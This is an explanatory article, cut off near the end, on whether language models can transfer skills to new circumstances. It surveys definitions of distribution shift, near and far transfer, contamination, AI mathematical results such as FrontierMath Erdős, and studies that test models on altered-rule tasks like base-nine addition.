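# Can language models transfer learned skills to new circumstances? The evidence on out-of-distribution generalisation

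## What does it mean to transfer a skill to new circumstances?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, and people use them to write software, answer questions and solve mathematical problems. Much of that work involves cases that the training text did not contain, and the ability to handle them is called generalisation. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of over 400 papers, describes generalisation roughly as transferring knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experience.

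Researchers disagree about how far language models can transfer skills to new circumstances. One claim is that models create new solutions but cannot adapt them to new settings on their own. Testing that claim requires a definition of a new setting. Researchers study changes ranging from a longer sum to a game whose rules the model has never seen.

### How a language model learns

Developers train a model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across web pages, books and computer code. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine each prediction, store what it learns. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task several times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the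 successful ones more likely.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but it can still learn from the prompt, the text that a user gives it. This is called in-context learning. For example, a user might show the model three solved problems in an invented notation and ask it to solve a fourth. A model can also write out intermediate steps before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) asked models to choose a household object to replace a missing tool. In one version of the prompt, they asked only for the choice. In another, they asked the model to assess every object first, which is a simple way to produce a chain of thought.

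A model often runs inside a harness, which is software that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), which tests programming in obscure languages, used a very small harness. It ran the model's program, returned the error messages to the model and allowed up to five attempts.

Whether a model has transferred a skill on its own depends on what help it had. It might solve a problem in a new notation because developers fine-tuned it on thousands of examples, because a user explained the notation in the prompt, or because the software around the model passed the work to a calculator. The model contributes a different amount to the same answer in each case.

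### The training distribution and four ways to leave it

A model's training distribution is the range of texts and tasks it learned from, with their relative frequencies. For an input x and its correct output y, P_train(x, y) is the probability of meeting that pair in training, and P_test(x, y) is the probability of meeting it in the test. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call a problem out-of-distribution (OOD) when P_train ≠ P_test. The goal is a model with the smallest expected error on pairs from P_test, but ordinary training reduces the average error on examples from P_train. Success in training carries over to the test if the two distributions match, but the model may fail badly if they differ.

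For decades researchers tested only the easy case, in which the test items are new but come from the same source as the training data. They shuffled a dataset, trained on one part and tested on the rest. Scores on GLUE, a popular set of language tests, rose from 60–70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 within a year. Hupkes and colleagues recount that other studies then found some models with excellent scores relied on shortcuts. In one kind of test, a model has to judge whether a second sentence contradicts a first. Models could often answer from the second sentence alone, because negation words tended to appear with contradictions in the data. The shortcut stopped working on data collected differently.

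The inequality P_train ≠ P_test leaves open what has changed. Hupkes and colleagues split the distribution into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often an input occurs, and P(y | x) describes which output is right for it. Suppose a model has learned base-ten addition from sums of numbers with up to five digits.

Now suppose the model is given two twenty-digit numbers to add. The inputs are new, but the rule is still to add column by column from the right and carry when a column reaches ten. Only the input distribution, P(x), has changed, which is called covariate shift. The model can get the sum right if it has learned to carry, but not if it has only stored a table of frequent sums. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, says that language models have some resilience to mild shifts of this sort because their training data is extensive. It warns, however,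 that performance can drop abruptly when the shift is severe, such as a move to another language or to highly specialised jargon.

Suppose next that the numbers stay short but the sum is in base nine. In base ten, 27 + 35 = 62, but in base nine the answer is 63. The 7 and 5 make one nine and three, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The same digits now have a different correct output, so P(y | x) has changed, which is called concept shift. According to the survey, a model may then have to relearn the task, for instance by fine-tuning. A person who understands carrying only has to replace ten with nine and keep the rest of the procedure. A familiar task with one rule changed is an altered-rule variant, which many papers call a counterfactual task.

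For language models, the distinction between new inputs and a changed rule is less clear than the formula suggests, because the user states the base in the prompt, which is itself the input. If x includes the words "in base nine", the correct answer to the whole prompt was always 63, so the rule has not changed and such prompts are just rare. Under either description, the practical question is whether the model can keep the steps that still hold and replace the one that does not.

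Addition can also be one step of a longer procedure, such as adding 27 and 35, reversing the digits of the result, and adding the reversed number to the original sum. The steps give 62, then 26, then 88. Each operation is familiar but the sequence may be new, and handling a new sequence correctly is compositional generalisation. Hupkes and colleagues define compositionality as systematically recombining learned elements to map new inputs built from them to the correct outputs. Formally, this is another change in P(x), like the longer numbers, but that description omits the fact that every part is common in training while the whole is rare or absent.

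In the last case, the model plays an unknown game without being told the rules or the goal, and has to find out both by acting. Both factors have changed. Addition may be useful if the game keeps a score, but the model isn't told to use it. Even here, something must carry over from training. Yu and colleagues note that no model can generalise when the test distribution bears no resemblance to the training distribution. A game that a newcomer can solve will share some features with earlier experience, such as objects that persist or actions that have regular effects.

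### Near and far transfer

Transfer means using a skill learned on one task to do better on another. Psychologists have studied it in people for over a century, and near transfer is usually distinguished from far transfer (Gobet and Sala, 2022, *Cognitive Training*). Near transfer is between closely related domains, such as from algebra to geometry, and far transfer is between loosely related ones, such as from algebra to Chinese. Gobet and Sala's laboratory example is the n-back task, in which a person watches a series of items and reports whether the current one matches the item n places earlier. Practice at 2-back produces near transfer if it improves performance at 3-back, and far transfer if it raises the score on an IQ test.

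Whether transfer counts as near or far is a judgement. Gobet and Sala think most cases are easy to decide, and they mention a graded scale on which a different kind of memory task still counts as "less near". *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, a systematic review, states that no official method is known for telling near from far, and it classes a comprehensive test of working memory as far. The same result can therefore be called near transfer in one paper and far transfer in another.

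Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901 that transfer depends on the elements that two tasks have in common. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* explains that near transfer should therefore be common and far transfer rare. Evidence from humans supports this prediction. Gobet and Sala combined 14 meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants, of training in working memory, video games, music, chess and exercise games. They found near transfer, but the average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations, and it fell to zero once they corrected for publication bias and counted only studies whose control group also did some activity.

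This makes a language model's failure at far transfer count somewhat less against it, since people mostly fail at it too. But those trials measured whether practice at one thing raises ability in general, not whether someone who can already add can work in base nine after hearing the rule. People have an advantage on that narrower question because they can use explicit rules. According to *How do we generalize?* (2021), humans and other primates also find it hard to generalise to a new region of stimuli, except when they can rely on such rules. A fair human comparison for base-nine addition is therefore an adult who has heard the rule.

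The common-elements theory is also harder to apply to a model than to a student. A large model's pretraining data usually includes both algebra and Chinese, whereas a student of algebra may never have studied Chinese. An apparent case of far transfer in a model may therefore draw on training material much closer to the test than its developers realise.

### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

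François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, made transfer central to a definition of intelligence in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He objected to the common practice of comparing machines with people at fixed tasks such as chess. He argued that developers can make a system skilled at a fixed task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge, which hides how well it generalises. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a model on a million base-nine sums will probably get a model that adds in base nine, but will learn little about whether the model could have adapted without those sums.

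Chollet's alternative was to measure how efficiently a system turns experience into new skill. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as the speed at which a system learns new tasks, given limited experience and innate priors. Priors are what the system has before it learns anything. Suppose two systems start with the same priors and reach the same score at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. By this measure, the first is more intelligent. The definition also accounts for how wide a range of tasks the system covers and how different they are from its experience.

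Chollet arranged generalisation in levels. The lowest is a program with no generalisation, such as one that plays noughts and crosses by searching every possible game. Local generalisation, or robustness, covers new inputs from a known distribution within a single task. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers a wide category of tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee, without further human help. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Base-ten sums of ordinary length require local generalisation, while an unknown game requires broad or extreme generalisation, depending on how strange it is. Following Chollet, Gjerde and colleagues treat these levels as regions of a spectrum rather than an ability that a system either has or lacks.

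Chollet also distinguished tasks that are new only to the system from tasks that are new to its developers as well. In the first case, the developers may have anticipated the task and prepared the system for it. Developer-aware generalisation is the stricter standard, which requires the task to be new to both. Chollet designed the ARC benchmarks with this standard in mind. They consist of visual puzzles and, in the latest version, games.

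*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a definition tied so tightly to one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude at those puzzles rather than general intelligence. It adds that the definition does not settle whether good performance on prompted tasks is enough. The objection about puzzles applies more to the benchmark than to the idea, since one can measure efficiency on any task where one can count the prior experience. For a large language model, though, outsiders can rarely make that count.

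### Contamination and degrees of novelty

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The model can then appear to work out an answer that it is recalling. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues that compared models' scores on GSM8k, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a new, uncontaminated counterpart. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems.

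Even after copies of the test are removed from the training data, it can be unclear whether a task is out-of-distribution. A model trained on much of the web has seen some amount of other languages, misspellings and number bases, so the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution has become blurry, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) puts it. Yu and colleagues regard defining a distribution shift for such models as an open problem. A drop in score after fine-tuning may reflect the test's distance from everything the model has ever read rather than its distance from the fine-tuning data.

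In small experiments, researchers can still clearly separate new circumstances from those covered in training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a model from scratch, letter by letter, on TinyStories, a collection of stories generated by GPT-4 and expected to contain no spelling mistakes. The training text should therefore have had practically no typos, and the researchers could control the size of the shift by choosing what share of the words to give one typo each. However, a small model trained on simple stories may behave quite differently from a large one.

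Researchers can't see the training data of closed commercial models, so they have to estimate how novel a task is. Sharma and Chopra did this by counting public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In May 2026 they found 684,596 tagged with Python, 2,028 with the deliberately awkward language Brainfuck and 11 with Shakespeare, whose programs look like the script of a play. By this measure, Shakespeare is much further from the training data than Brainfuck, though both appear on the web. They also distinguish such languages from close variants of Python, where a model can reuse what it has learned about Python almost directly. Rarity is an imperfect proxy for novelty because these languages are also difficult by design. Sharma and Chopra ran the same 80 problems in Python, which shows whether the problems are too hard but not whether the languages are.

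Researchers commonly use three methods to make tests that a model cannot pass from memory. One is to alter a known task and compare scores on the two versions. Wu and colleagues did this with models of GPT-4's generation, which did worse on the altered tasks, such as base-nine addition. The original task serves as a control because it shows whether the model has the skill in its usual form. But the altered task may be harder in itself, and it may not be new to the model, because textbooks explain base nine.

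Another method is to sample tasks from a formal family, which is a set generated by a rule. Addition problems are one example. A web-sized corpus could contain many of the sums for the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, but there are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so nearly every random draw will be new. The experimenter can also raise one quantity at a time, such as the number of digits or steps. This method rules out memory of the particular item, though the model may still have practised thousands of others from the same family.

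The remaining method is to keep the tasks private. ARC has a public set for development and a hidden set for official scores. Developers can still prepare for the type of task, and Vahdati and colleagues report that the winners of the 2025 ARC contest needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to do so. Some test makers instead publish new problems continually, so that the latest ones postdate a model's training, but this protection is temporary. Yu and colleagues point out that later training sets may include the photographs in ObjectNet, which were taken specially so that no model could have seen them.

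## Do models create new solutions, and why might they still fail to adapt them?

The claim that models create new solutions but cannot adapt them to new settings on their own combines three assertions, each of which can be true while the others are false. The first is that models produce solutions nobody had before. The second is that they fail to carry a solution or skill into a different setting. The third is that they can make this transfer only with human help.

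The claim about new solutions would fail if the supposed discoveries turned out to be wrong, already in the literature, or based on ideas that people had supplied. The claim about adaptation would be weakened if a model that has a skill in its usual form could use it nearly as well after the setting changes. If the model did so with only a general description of the task, without hints about the method or extra training on similar cases, that would also count against the claim about human help.

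One well-documented case of a model adapting a solution without help is enough to refute the literal claim that models cannot do so. The weaker claim that they adapt solutions unreliably is harder to refute, and testing it requires success rates.

### Who holds what

In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a five-level scale of AI creativity whose wording is close to the claim. At level 2, a system creates "valuable, novel solutions" within the constraints of a task. At level 3, it also generalises skills to new tasks and integrates ideas across domains. Level 4 includes "adapting its outputs to evolving domains". On this scale, a system can produce novel work without being able to transfer or adapt it. The accompanying text lists adaptability to shifting environments among the human capabilities that AI systems cannot replicate.

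The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, which rates systems as of November 2024, places AI as a whole at level 3 for creativity, but its example is AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in board games. The OECD's experts call language models "typical level 2 systems" for creativity because their reliance on human text keeps their output close to existing knowledge. On the separate scale for knowledge, learning and memory, however, language models reach level 3, which includes generalising to novel situations.

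These ratings are weak evidence about current models because they predate nearly all the results below, and the OECD acknowledges that no comprehensive benchmark of AI creativity exists. The levels are also hard to apply. One example of a level 4 task is writing a wedding speech that connects events from the couple's lives, which chatbots now do routinely.

In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which covers evidence up to October 2025, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) list generalising to solve novel problems among the areas where AI lags behind people. They cite the 2025 indicators for that list, so it isn't an independent finding. They also report that experts still disagree about how models work. Some think models rely mainly on sophisticated memorisation and interpolation, and that their vast knowledge hides weak reasoning. Others reject this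 description, and Hobbs and colleagues say recent evidence shows advanced models performing key elements of reasoning at least to some extent.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well near their training examples and poorly beyond them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has tested models on altered versions of familiar puzzles to see whether they have learned the underlying rule or only the puzzles' usual form.

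Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, makes a different objection in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (September 2026). He accepts that computers can make discoveries, including some that people could not, in a closed space, where the data are clean or the rules fixed. His example of the limit is BACON, a program that its supporters in the 1980s credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, but Kepler also had to decide which observations counted as data and which were noise. Collins thinks scientists make such decisions as members of a community, inventing new language as they go, and that a language model only imitates membership.

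Researchers who see real generalisation often point to mathematics. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. He used to criticise their use as a measure of AI progress, because many of those that AI had solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. But in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call the AI solutions to three famous problems on the site a "watershed moment" for AI in mathematical research. *About FrontierMath* (2026), from the AI-measurement research organisation Epoch AI, describes such results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to the field.

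### Tests on open problems

A model cannot recall the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but someone has to check that the problem really is unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as "open", replied that the label meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he had missed.

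Adamczewski and Bloom summarise broader objections that the mathematician Terence Tao raised in a 2026 lecture. He said that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and the number of attempts. He added that outsiders do not know how much guidance mathematicians gave, or how much of a solution was already in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to address these objections. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person resolved them. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The model works without human guidance or internet access, but it has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits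 of $300 and 72 hours.

Epoch AI ran five models and published the results on 1 September 2026. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Astra's prices were not yet public, so Epoch used stand-in prices, which gave it nearly twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore excluded a third solution, which cost $405.

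Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different software settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
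| 1 | Sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Growth rates in networks that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

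These are new solutions by any ordinary standard, because no proof was public when the models were trained, a program checked each result, and nobody guided the model towards a method. Astra also found more than one argument for some problems. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three.

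Mathematicians had also failed on these problems, often for decades, so the low success rate does not show that models rarely create anything new. The Lean requirement may also exclude some successes. An earlier OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in an 18-page written proof, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the written proof could cite. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and credits many of the solutions to a large release by OpenAI that month.

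### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published that release on 6 October 2026. It consists of 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant. If each family answers one of those problems and every result holds, the model succeeded on about 9% of them.

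It is uncertain how many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are correct. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI withdrew three within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the results as confirmed by an advisory group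 of mathematicians, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them.

A Lean proof shows that the formal statement follows, but the written paper may still contain a different argument. This happened with an earlier result from OpenAI. In September, the company claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a real solution.

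OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper in the October release came from a single prompt to a single agent, which would be evidence against the idea that models need human help. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget, says people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* also notes that two prominent results, including one related to the Riemann hypothesis, did not follow the standard procedure. The Epoch experiment covers far fewer solutions, but it is better evidence on whether models need human help because Epoch disclosed its software, budget and failures.

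### Disputes over where the ideas came from

A Lean checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but not whether it depends on human ideas that the announcement leaves out. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on Navier–Stokes themselves, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

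A similar dispute arose in biology after Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude may still have contributed, but the announcement is poor evidence of unaided discovery.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate invention from recall. They had a model turn each of 1,214 abstracts from ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, into a problem statement without the solution. Other models then proposed and revised solutions. All the models had training cutoffs before the conference's submission deadline. The strongest solver, GPT-OSS-120B, produced a feasible and complete proposal for 74% of one set of problems under strict grading, compared with 44% for Qwen-235B.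 GPT-OSS-120B's proposals matched the published method only 15–20% of the time on the strict criterion, but many of the rest counted as valid alternatives.

However, the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the same model that produced the best-scoring proposals, and people checked only some of the proposals. The scores therefore reflect that model's ratings of how sound the written proposals were. Mishra and colleagues also found the models' problem-solving "highly sensitive to framing". This matters for adaptation because a skill that depends on how someone describes the problem will not transfer well to new circumstances.

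### Why creating does not entail adapting

Many of the mathematical successes combine search with a checker. The model writes a candidate proof, Lean reports an error, and the model revises the proof or starts again. Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and k = 60, the chance of at least one correct attempt is about 95%. A model that nearly always fails on a single attempt can therefore solve the problem almost every time if a reliable checker picks out a correct attempt. Without a checker, the user has 60 answers, about three of them right, and no way of telling which.

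Much of the setting also stays the same when a model works on an open conjecture. The statement is precise, the goal is known, and the rules of proof are the ones the model learned in training. This is covariate shift without concept shift, because the input is new but the relation between inputs and correct outputs is unchanged.

Adapting a skill often starts from a less complete description, and someone first has to recognise that an old method applies. A small experiment by Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik tested this recognition on its own. Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task* describes one item, drawing a circle using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is associated with drawing but does not help, whereas one can trace round the base of the teapot. Children chose correctly about 85% of the time and GPT-4 76%, but Gjerde and colleagues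 later found that GPT-4o matched people on a similar task if it wrote out its reasoning first.

Research requires the same kind of recognition over weeks rather than seconds. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This fits the distinction between work a program can check, such as whether code runs, and judgements about what would answer the question. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail this way.

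Adapting a skill also doesn't show that someone has created a new solution. A student who is told the rule for base nine and then adds correctly has adapted a skill without creating anything new to mathematics.

### The reply that a proof is itself a transfer

A good objection to this separation is that mathematicians usually solve an open problem by applying a known method where nobody had made it work before. Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, even when the final arrangement is new. If so, a model that finds such a solution has recognised that an old method fits a new problem, which contradicts the claim that it cannot.

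Problem 1, for example, concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Powers of two work, since the 16 subsets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the sums 0 to 15. Erdős asked how small the largest number, N, can be, and conjectured that it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ (N ≥ c · 2ⁿ for some constant c > 0). The best earlier construction reached N ≈ 0.22 · 2ⁿ. Astra proved that for any ε > 0 there are such sets with N ≤ ε · 2ⁿ, so the conjecture is false.

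The problem concerns sums of whole numbers, but Astra's argument uses linear algebra. The conjecture doesn't involve matrices, so Astra had to find the connection itself. Its argument constructs a sequence of ever larger square matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero, then builds the sets of numbers from the matrices. Bloom later reinterpreted the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found that more natural.

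Mathematics is a closed space, as Collins could answer, in the sense that a checker can decide whether a proof is valid. But a checker can't identify which branch of mathematics to draw on or which intermediate results to aim for. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. They use his remark to show that their benchmark measures solving problems rather than finding them. The remark also counts in Astra's favour, because a model that proves a long-standing conjecture without guidance has to find its own lemmas.

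It is harder to judge how far the methods were transferred. Linear algebra is used throughout mathematics, and the training data probably include many examples of it being applied to problems about whole numbers. If so, this would be near transfer. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method, and that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a reworked old one.

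Even so, the reply shows that the claim, taken literally, is false for mathematics, because Astra made known methods work on problems where nobody else had, without human guidance. It does not show that a model can adapt the solutions it creates, because Bloom chose the problems so that solving one would not immediately solve another, and the benchmark does not test whether a model can use a method it has just invented on a different problem.

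## What happens when a familiar problem is altered?

GPT-6 Astra's proofs don't show whether a model can reuse a skill when the problem changes. Researchers test this by altering one thing about a problem the model already solves. If the model has the general skill and the change makes the problem no harder, its score should stay the same. A lower score suggests that the model relied on something specific to the familiar version.

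For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten. In base nine, 7 + 2 makes exactly one nine, so the last digit is 0, with 1 to carry. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also makes one nine, so its digit is 0 too, and the carried 1 makes the answer 100. A model that has mostly learned which answers go with which sums will tend to write 89 even when the sum is in base nine.

A lower score may also be due to chance, to the altered problem being harder, or to the model reading the question in a different but reasonable way. A comparison with people helps to show whether the new version is harder, but some of the best-known studies rely on assumptions about human performance instead of measurements.

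### New rules for old tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2 on 11 tasks and on variants of them with altered rules. They describe a task as a function that turns an input into an output under certain conditions, such as the number base in arithmetic. The default conditions are the ones most text assumes, and the variants change them but keep the general procedure. The variants included addition in a different number base, chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero.

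A model might fail simply because it ignored the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question under the same rule. For base nine, they asked which number comes after a given one. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on this check and on adding two-digit numbers.

| Base | Comprehension check | Answer only | With chain of thought | With chain of thought and 16 examples |
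|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base nine but usually failed to add in it. Other tasks showed the same pattern. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 worked out the result of 73.5% of ordinary Python programs, but only 24.8% when list indices started at one instead of zero. Its accuracy on logic problems fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense.

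GPT-4 was more accurate in more common bases, which is good evidence that it depended on familiarity. Bases eight and sixteen are common in computing, whereas nine and eleven are closer to ten but rarer in text. Wu and colleagues accept that base nine may be slightly harder than base ten, because its sums have more digits on average, but difficulty doesn't explain the differences between the other bases. Without examples, GPT-4 did much better in base sixteen than in base nine, even though base sixteen needs six extra digit symbols.

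GPT-4's score of 38.6% in base nine doesn't show that it lacked the skill. The score is far above chance, and a model that had only stored base-ten sums would have scored close to zero, as Claude did with 0.2%. Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's score to 88.4%. In base eight, a single example raised it from 60.2% to 97.3%. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist along a continuum. They also found that models that did better on the default tasks usually did better on the variants. Because the worked examples are a form of human help, they show that GPT-4 could learn to apply the rule, but not that it would do so unaided.

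Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people might also do worse under a time limit, but would manage the new rule if they had time to reason and revise.

All of those models date from 2023. Two studies from 2025 applied the method to newer but fairly small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* altered problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by stating a false rule that the model had to use. The model got credit only if it applied that rule and no other. Two RL-trained Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, did far worse than on the ordinary problems. Three PhD students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% to be unambiguous and 95% solvable, so unclear wording can account for only a small part of the drop.

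*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) tested open models from the Mistral, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. With a chain of thought, only three of five models were robust to altered premises. When the models instead translated each problem into formal logic and a separate program, a theorem prover, did the deduction, the performance gap between original and altered problems fell below 5% for every model and was not statistically significant. A prover applies the same rules whether or not the premises are plausible. This suggests that the models usually translated the altered problems correctly but had trouble reasoning from them.

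### Altered alphabets

A similar dispute concerns analogies between strings of letters. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, then i j k l should change to i j k m, because the rule replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu compared GPT-3 with 57 university students on such problems, including harder ones in which the rule had to be applied to groups of letters. They concluded that language models had developed an ability to reason by analogy without being trained for the task.

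The alphabet is one of the most common sequences in text, so GPT-3 may have relied on having seen it often. *Response* (2023), a critical commentary, argued that the original tests could not establish a general ability. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tested whether the ability was general by putting the alphabet in a new order. If the new order begins h, q, b, t, the same rule turns h q b into h q t. Lewis and Mitchell also used a comprehension check from Wu and colleagues, asking the models for the letters before and after a given one.

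Lewis and Mitchell also gave the problems to people and collected 1,876 answers on the simplest kind. People remained highly accurate on those problems with the new alphabets, but the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. The comparison with people is better evidence than a model's score alone, because it shows that the new order did not make the simple problems much harder for someone who understands the rule.

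In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the critics had misunderstood some of the original materials. They also presented evidence that language models can solve the reordered-alphabet problems. The two findings are compatible, because a model may be able to apply the rule to a new alphabet under favourable conditions and still do it much less reliably than a person.

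### New names and numbers

A milder alteration changes a problem's details but keeps its rule. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates. They filled each template 50 times with new names and numbers, producing 5,000 problems that needed the same steps as the originals. In a separate test, they added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. They tested 25 models, five of which appear below.

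| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing the numbers in a problem lowered models' scores more than changing the names. A model's score also varied from one set of 100 problems to the next, which they found striking. They suggested that models match a question to similar ones from training instead of reasoning formally.

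Much of that variation is what chance would produce. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, treated each answer as an independent trial with success probability p. The number of correct answers out of N then has variance

N · p · (1 − p)

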